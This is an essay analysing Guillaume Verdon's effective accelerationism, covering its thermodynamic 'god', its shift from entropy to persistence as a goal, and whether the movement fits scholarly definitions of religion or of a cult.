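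Verdon seems to know this. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview from the same month, he said that one company or country with far more capable AI than the rest could model the others completely and dominate them. He accused the AI company Anthropic of being obsessed with building a "singleton", a single AI in overall control, and thought it might be close to succeeding. To prevent this, he wants open-source AI and rival labs. That is a coherent political position, but it means people have to act to prevent a machine god.

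The definition also leaves the thermo god oddly neutral between one AI and many. If the god is the process that generates life and intelligence, then a single AI that outcompeted everything else would be as much its product as a rainforest is. Verdon's preference for many AIs is a good one, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

### From entropy to persistence

Verdon also described e/acc's goal differently in the Manifold interview, which he recorded with the theoretical physicist Steve Hsu in Berkeley at Manifest, a conference full of people who worry about AI. In the 2022 notes, the favoured futures were those that turned more free energy into entropy. With Fridman, Verdon still said that the universe "wants to produce more entropy", but he measured civilization's progress by the energy it uses. With Hsu, he put persistence first, saying, "I'm just trying to maximize the coherence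 time of civilization". Coherence time, a term from his old field, is how long a quantum state survives before noise from its surroundings destroys it.

Verdon doesn't regard these as rival goals. He argues that anything that persists has to capture free energy to maintain itself, and has to become smarter to predict a complicated environment, so that energy, intelligence and persistence rise together. Physics does connect some of them. The free energy of a system at a fixed temperature is

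F = E − TS

where E is its energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. Knowing more about a system's microscopic arrangement lowers the entropy one has to assign to it, and so raises the work one can extract. At room temperature, though, one bit of knowledge is worth at most 3 × 10^-21 joules. Intelligence is useful to a civilization because it helps people build power stations and cure diseases, which is a different reason.

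For the link with persistence Verdon relies on Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who holds that living things survive by keeping their surprise low. Friston's theory also has a quantity called free energy, but it is a different one. It comes from statistics, and it sets an upper limit on surprise:

Friston's free energy ≥ −ln (probability of what the organism senses)

Organisms are supposed to minimize *this* free energy, whereas e/acc wants to capture as much of the physicist's kind as it can. The two may be related in living things, since an animal that predicts its surroundings well will find more food, but the shared name isn't evidence of that. Verdon said he was working on papers with people from Friston's circle to make the argument properly.

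Persistence is a better goal than entropy, since someone who wants civilization to last can be glad when an inhabited star escapes a black hole. But energy and persistence can also disagree, as two invented civilizations show:

| | Steady | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Power used | 2 × 10^13 watts | 10^17 watts |
| Kardashev rating | 0.73 | 1.1 |
| Lifetime | 1 million years | 1,000 years |
| Total energy used | 2 × 10^19 watt-years | 10^20 watt-years |

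The fast civilization has the higher rating and uses five times as much energy in total, but the steady one lasts a thousand times longer. If both give off heat at the same temperature, the fast one also produces five times as much entropy.

Verdon would say that the steady civilization is impossible, because one that stops growing gets outcompeted or destroyed. His slogan is "accelerate or die", and he gave Hsu the example of an asteroid that would wipe out a stagnant Earth but could be stopped by an accelerated one. This is a reasonable argument for having *some* technology, but NASA had already changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it in 2022, when humanity's rating was about 0.73. Many organisms also survive while hardly growing. Bacterial spores, for example, last for very long periods by almost shutting down.

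It is also unclear what is supposed to persist. Verdon himself described a trade-off in which a species that never changes will eventually die out, while one that changes quickly loses its connection with what it was. He expects humans to try every route, including genetic engineering and merging with machines, and expects machines with no human part to exist alongside them. He said he was "at peace" with all of these outcomes. If a civilization of machines replaced us and lasted a billion years, would that be a long coherence time for our civilization, or would ours have ended on the day they took over? Measuring energy cannot settle this question, which is the main concern of most people who fear AI.

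Verdon also wants persistence to replace pleasure and pain as the measure of what is good. He thinks pain is only a noisy signal that survival is at risk, so we should aim at survival directly. When rationalists (members of a Bay Area community concerned with clear reasoning and AI risk) ask why he wants to maximize suffering, he replies that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics. But if two operations give a patient the same chance of survival and only one comes with an anaesthetic, nearly everyone can tell which is better. Verdon makes such judgments himself. In the same interview he said that we can choose not to cause "unnecessary suffering", and he preferred engineering humans to suit Mars over letting great numbers suffer and die there until a few adapted.

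The new goal of maximizing a civilization's expected lifetime brings Verdon closer to his opponents than he may like. If a civilization has the same chance of ending every year, its expected lifetime in years is one divided by that chance. Cutting the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 makes it last ten times as long on average, however much energy it uses. Hsu made a similar point to him, suggesting that AI safety people would welcome as much variety as possible so long as the risk of disaster for humans stayed very low. Verdon answered that this can't be done, because suppressing variety also suppresses the rare, enormous successes. Startup investors think this way, and it works for them because they can lose most of their bets and still get rich on one, but someone trying to maximize the lifetime of a single civilization has no others to make up for losing it.

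### How much of this does Verdon believe?

Verdon has been open about playing a character. He told Fridman that he used to push his own thoughts "to a bit more extreme", although the two identities were merging in his mind even before Forbes named him. He told Manifold that Jezos was an "instrumental character". Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes and the Bay Area leaned heavily towards AI safety, so he put Jezos at the opposite extreme, even though his own opinions might fall in between. A single Jezos tweet is therefore poor evidence of how strongly Verdon believes anything.

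But the joking isn't evidence of disbelief either. Verdon told Fridman it was a way to "sneak in deep truths within a package of humor and memes", because it is hard to argue with a meme without looking foolish. The tactic worked. Critics who attack the thermodynamic god look humourless, but they can't ignore it without leaving out the part of e/acc that is meant to justify the rest.

Verdon's serious statements are better evidence of what he believes than his jokes. The tweet with three likes had almost no audience, so he had little reason to perform. He gave his answer about the "why" seriously, near the end of a long and friendly interview. He also left a secure career in quantum computing to found a company built on thermodynamics. It is hard to doubt that he thinks a physical process produced life and intelligence, that this process is good, and that people should extend it.

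Verdon doesn't seem to believe in a god who wants things or listens to anyone. He told Manifold that he is a materialist. He has also questioned his own moment of inspiration, which people founding a faith on a revelation don't usually do. He told Fridman that the idea for his computer had felt as though it was "being beamed from space" while he lay shaking in bed, then asked himself whether he really believed that, and said he didn't think so.

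The question is harder because Verdon believes that optimism about the future is self-fulfilling, an idea he calls hyperstition. Someone who believes this has a reason to predict a glorious future more confidently than the evidence supports. Verdon told Fridman that a sense of higher purpose is inspiring, then called it "a sort of neuro hack" that gives people energy to work late. He may well feel the purpose and use it at the same time, as many preachers and coaches do.

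Some of Verdon's audience take his message seriously, whatever he intends. He told Manifold that he gets messages "all the time" from people who had been depressed about AI and were "saved" by finding a more hopeful moral framework. He said that some of them went on to start companies, and that these messages are the reason he keeps going.

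## Who calls e/acc a religion, and how well the word fits

Journalists began calling e/acc a cult or a religion in the autumn of 2023, mostly without giving much argument for the label. That October, The Information published a report by Margaux MacColl headlined "It's a Cult". The quotation marks suggest that the headline quotes someone, but it gives no name. The following February, Dodds's report for The Independent, *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, attributed the word "cult" to an unnamed businessman put off by the movement's us-versus-them talk. Ben's Bites' *Inside e/acc, the new religion in Silicon Valley* uses "religion" in its title, but the article describes memes, famous supporters and opposition to regulation, which a political campaign can also have.

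Critics who give reasons for calling e/acc a religion mostly point to its account of the future. In Truthdig, Émile Torres calls Verdon's vision "eschatological". Eschatology is the branch of theology concerned with the last things, traditionally death, judgement, heaven and hell (Schwarz, 2025, *Conjuring the End*). Torres traces e/acc's hopes to older movements such as extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism whose name survives in that of Verdon's company, Extropic. Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru group seven such movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether that label is informative. It does help show where e/acc got its hopes, but a movement isn't a religion just because it grew out of transhumanism.

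Schwarz, a political theorist, goes further and argues that e/acc and effective altruism are two sides of one "quasi-spiritual coin". In her account, both tell stories of doom and glory in which AI decides everything, and the stories needn't be coherent to work. She says investors benefit because people who believe a superior being is coming will pay more for the companies that promise to build it. That may well be true of some investors. But Schwarz also counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an adherent of e/acc, although Torres points out that Altman had called for government regulation of AI.

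Schwarz also describes AI itself as the "quasi-deity", and a November 2023 headline about Silicon Valley in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung translates as "Their god is AI". Verdon's god is different. In the slogan that Reason quotes, the thermodynamic god created *us*, while rival companies are building an artificial god. Showing that people in the industry worship AI therefore doesn't show anything about the thermodynamic god.

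### Silicon Valley belief in general

Some of the best-known religious readings are about more than e/acc. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, calls Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" an "apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress" and finds the words "we believe" in it at least 113 times. That is about once every 44 words in a text of about 5,000 words, so the manifesto does have the form of a creed. But it expresses faith in technology and markets, which many people share without having any view on entropy.

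In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes a "cult of AI" whose believers expect all-knowing machines to solve humanity's problems, with Elon Musk as her main example. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) interprets Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as a vision of paradise rather than as economics. These essays are evidence that religious hopes are common among technology leaders, but Musk's hopes aren't necessarily part of e/acc.

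In *God is a Fiery Accelerant* (Techgnosis, 2025), Erik Davis writes that he had expected technologists who want to overcome every natural limit to fall out with conservative Christians who want to defend such limits. He now thinks the two groups are instead merging into a Christian transhumanism, with the investor Peter Thiel as its most influential figure. One of his examples is Code & Cosmos, a San Francisco gathering on faith and technology hosted by Garry Tan, a prominent e/acc supporter. This fits Joe Lonsdale's claim that e/acc, at least in its milder form, is compatible with religion.

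### Money, markets and morale

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White calls e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" over the tech industry's old impulses. She thinks e/acc uses physics to attract technologists because they tend to trust things that sound scientific. She also asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and then concluded that their own fortunes were indefensible.

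White's question is a good test of any creed. Religions regularly require sacrifices, such as giving up a tenth of one's income or fasting during the day for a month. E/acc calls for investors to invest and engineers to build, which they were already doing. Verdon himself did make sacrifices. The New Atlantis reports that after leaving a large technology company he sold his car, moved in with his parents and took out a loan to start a business, buying $100,000 worth of graphics chips. But founders who have no such beliefs about the universe make that kind of sacrifice too.

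Xenogothic, who still identifies as an accelerationist, complains that e/acc has lost accelerationism's revolutionary aim. In Xenogothic's account, the older left-wing accelerationists hoped to speed up the desires that capitalism creates but cannot satisfy, so that something else would replace capitalism, while e/acc just wants more of it. When Tan defended the movement as nonpartisan and called himself a centrist, Xenogothic took this as an admission that e/acc isn't revolutionary. The criticism fairly describes e/acc's economics, but a future in which machines replace biological humans would be a bigger change than most revolutionaries have wanted.

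Nadia Asparouhova, who welcomes e/acc in The New Atlantis as an overdue corrective to gloom, attributes its appeal to morale. The movement grew out of late-night audio chats on Twitter during the pandemic, among engineers who felt that their employers and the wider culture despised their work. Verdon recalled wanting an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Dodds nearly the same explanation, but as a criticism. He called e/acc a balm for highly paid researchers who are automating other people's jobs, because it gives them a cosmic story in which they are the heroes.

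So an admirer and an opponent agree that e/acc gives its members consolation and purpose, but disagree about whether the members deserve them. People get both from religion, but also from armies and good jobs, so we need a definition of religion to decide whether e/acc is one.

### Two religious readers of the same physics

Giulio Prisco has long written about the overlap between religion and futurism. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he agrees with the *Notes* that people should align themselves with the will of the universe. He looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. But he thinks explaining how life and consciousness emerge will require new physics, perhaps very different from today's. Since he doubts that current physics is enough to support the religious-sounding conclusion about the universe's will, the thermodynamics can't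 be what attracts him to it.

Jeremy England, whose papers e/acc draws on, is an ordained rabbi. His book *Every Life Is on Fire* (2020) pairs his physics with passages from the Hebrew Bible, including the story of Moses and the burning bush. The bush burns without being consumed, much as an animal constantly burns fuel and stays intact. England doesn't treat the physics as a replacement for God. When a character in Dan Brown's novel *Origin* used his theory to argue that God was unnecessary, England objected in The Wall Street Journal in 2017 that his work could not disprove God.

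An atheist in a novel, a rabbi and a movement with a thermodynamic god have therefore all used the same ideas about driven matter. None of them got their theology from the equations, which have terms for work and heat but not for God or purpose.

### Spiritual beings

The anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings in *Primitive Culture* (1871), which is the shortest standard definition. He meant souls, spirits and gods, which believers think can influence events and be pleased or offended by what people do.

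By this definition e/acc is not a religion, at least as Verdon presents it. His god is a physical process, which has no mind. Some followers go further. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organized an e/acc gathering of about 65 people, told Dodds that building AI is "literally" in line with the "fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". Someone who believes that the universe really wills things comes closer to meeting Tylor's definition. But Pandey also said that e/acc's ethics matched the "utility function" he was already optimizing, and most people wouldn't describe meeting a god in such engineering terms.

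A future AI would not be a spiritual being in Tylor's sense. A young machine learning scientist told Dodds that both e/acc and its opponents believe "we are going to create God within the next 20 years". A superintelligent machine could know what people do and respond to it, but it would be a physical object running on electricity, and those who expect it think that people will have built it.

Failing this test doesn't settle whether e/acc is a religion, because, as the sociologist Émile Durkheim pointed out, the test would exclude forms of Buddhism in which gods play no important part.

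### Sacred things and a church

In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), Durkheim defines a religion as a unified system of beliefs and practices about sacred things, meaning things set apart and forbidden, that unites its followers into a single moral community called a church. His definition does not mention spirits.

What a group treats as sacrilege can show what it holds sacred. Andreessen's manifesto describes deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, as a form of murder, and Schwarz notes that bureaucracy, sustainability and ethics are among the things it calls "The Enemy". Slowing technology down therefore looks like a taboo. But sacred things in Durkheim's sense are kept away from ordinary use, as Catholics do with consecrated bread. E/acc admires energy, computer chips and markets, and wants everybody to use as much of them as possible. Its founder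 also jokes about the god, which believers rarely do about what they hold most sacred.

It is harder to find anything like a church in e/acc. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the movement to raise birth rates, looked into e/acc as a possible ally and told Dodds that it didn't seem to have "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that". He overstated this, since Pandey organized a gathering and Ben's Bites mentions conferences. But supporters don't share much of a moral life. Nick Davidov, an investor, told Dodds that for him e/acc is about solving problems "here and now", and he doesn't care about the cosmic destiny.

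Durkheim included the church in his definition of religion to separate it from magic. He wrote that a magician has a clientele, not a church, and that the clients may have nothing to do with one another. Jezos's account fits that description well, since most of its tens of thousands of followers have probably never met.

### Family resemblance

In *The World's Religions* (1989), Ninian Smart, a scholar of religion, described seven dimensions along which traditions resemble one another: doctrine, story, ethics, ritual, experience, social organization and material things. He did not look for a single essential feature, and a tradition can be strong in some dimensions and weak in others. Authority has its own row in the table, although Smart treats it as part of social organization.

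| Dimension | What e/acc has | What e/acc lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The 2022 *Notes*, which run from entropy to the stars | Any belief that a supporter must accept |
| Story of origins and ends | Flows of energy produced life, which will fill the galaxy or stagnate and die | Judgement, or an afterlife for individuals |
| Ethics | One main command, to build and help civilization grow | Guidance on lying, marriage or caring for a sick parent |
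| Ritual | Slogans and a well-known party | A calendar, or rites for birth and death |
| Community | Online chats and occasional gatherings | Congregations |
| Authority | A founder whom people listen to | Anyone who can admit or expel members |
| Experience | Relief from despair about AI | Prayer, or a practice meant to bring the experience about |
| Material things | Banners and hoodies | Holy objects or places |

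The most religious part of e/acc is its story of where people came from, what they are for, and what will happen if they fail. But the story is about civilization rather than the individual. An engineer who spends forty years working to speed up technology will probably die long before humanity uses the whole output of a star. E/acc offers that engineer only the thought of having helped, while a Christian who lives well can hope to see heaven.

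The party took place in November 2023. Roose writes in *The Automation Race* that hundreds of people, mostly young men, packed into a three-storey San Francisco nightclub a few hours after an OpenAI event nearby. Verdon's company co-sponsored the party, and the musician Grimes played, though she told people that she deeply disagreed with e/acc and wanted to perform in "enemy territory". Her disagreement alone is weak evidence that the party wasn't religious, because churches have employed unbelieving organists for centuries. But a ritual is something a community repeats because of what it means, and this was mostly a party with slogans on the wall.

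Dodds found a wiki that calls Jezos "the primary leader of the leaderless movement". That description is about right, because people in e/acc take notice of what he writes but face no consequences for ignoring it.

Experience matters more than the table suggests. Verdon reports messages from people "saved" from depression about AI. Prisco describes such an experience of his own in Turing Church, where he writes that his mind "went on fire" when he discovered extropianism in the 1990s, and that e/acc gives him similar vibes. These experiences may be sincere and life-changing, but people also have them outside religion, for example when they discover socialism or a band.

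The supporters of a football club are a useful comparison on the same list. They have almost no doctrine and no theory of the cosmos, but they gather every week in a special place, wear the club's colours, sing songs their grandparents sang, and weep when the team is relegated. E/acc is stronger than the football club in written ideas, including doctrine and a theory of the cosmos, but weaker in most things that require people to gather in person.

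Smart also applied his dimensions to secular worldviews, including Marxism, and found many of them there. He was still reluctant to call Marxism a religion, partly because Marxists see themselves as opposed to religion. That reason applies less well to e/acc, whose founder has called it a "meta-religion". But whatever the founder calls it, it would be odd to say that Davidov belongs to a religion because he wants fewer regulations. Describing e/acc as a worldview that some supporters hold religiously fits both him and Pandey.

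### Control and the cost of leaving

Whether e/acc is a cult is a separate question, because a group can be a cult without believing in a god. A cult is harmful to the extent that it controls its members and makes it hard for them to leave. In the Peoples Temple, members gave up their property and followed Jim Jones to a remote settlement in Guyana, where armed guards watched them.

E/acc is not known to have any comparable control over its supporters. Nobody decides whom they marry or what they read, and they can leave in seconds by deleting "e/acc" from their profiles. Leaving could be harder for a few people. A young founder who needs money from investors with "e/acc" in their own profiles might hesitate to mock it in public. But that is ordinary pressure to please investors, and it would exist if they shared some other interest.

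The evidence is better for the groupthink that Lex Fridman worried about. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, many e/acc supporters immediately took it as an attack by AI "doomers". One entrepreneur called it a "terrorist opening salvo" within eight hours. A person familiar with the board's thinking later told Dodds that existential risk had played little role, and that the board was mainly worried about Altman escaping oversight. The supporters had interpreted an event they knew very little about to fit what they already believed, which is a real fault but also a common one in party politics.

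Maréchal uses "cult" to express a different worry, that very rich believers will impose their plans on everybody else. If she is right, the danger would be just as serious if the billionaires had reached their plans by sober calculation and were free to change their minds.

### An insult that both sides use

Accelerationists also use religious language about their opponents. Verdon has repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult", according to Dodds, and bayeslord, another e/acc founder, calls people who fear AI "apocalyptoids". When each side calls the other a religion, the word often means little more than a group of people who are very sure of something the speaker thinks is wrong.

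Effective altruism also fails Tylor's definition, since it requires no belief in spirits, but it fits Durkheim's better than e/acc does. Dodds describes adherents living in group houses and attending their own social functions. Citation Needed reports that some give away a substantial part of their income and live modestly, while prominent figures defended spending £15 million on an Oxford manor for conferences. This is much more like a church than anything e/acc has, so a critic who calls e/acc a religion because of its community has more reason to call effective altruism one.

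Whether e/acc resembles a religion doesn't settle who is right about AI. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. The resemblance was real, but later observations supported Lemaître's theory.

Kahn may be right that Musk's prediction about money is a sermon, but it also has a date, so people will be able to check it in 2036. E/acc's other factual claims can be checked too, such as whether England's formula applies to the whole universe or whether many competing AIs would be safer than one. Whether these claims are true doesn't depend on whether the person who made them was joking, praying or raising money.
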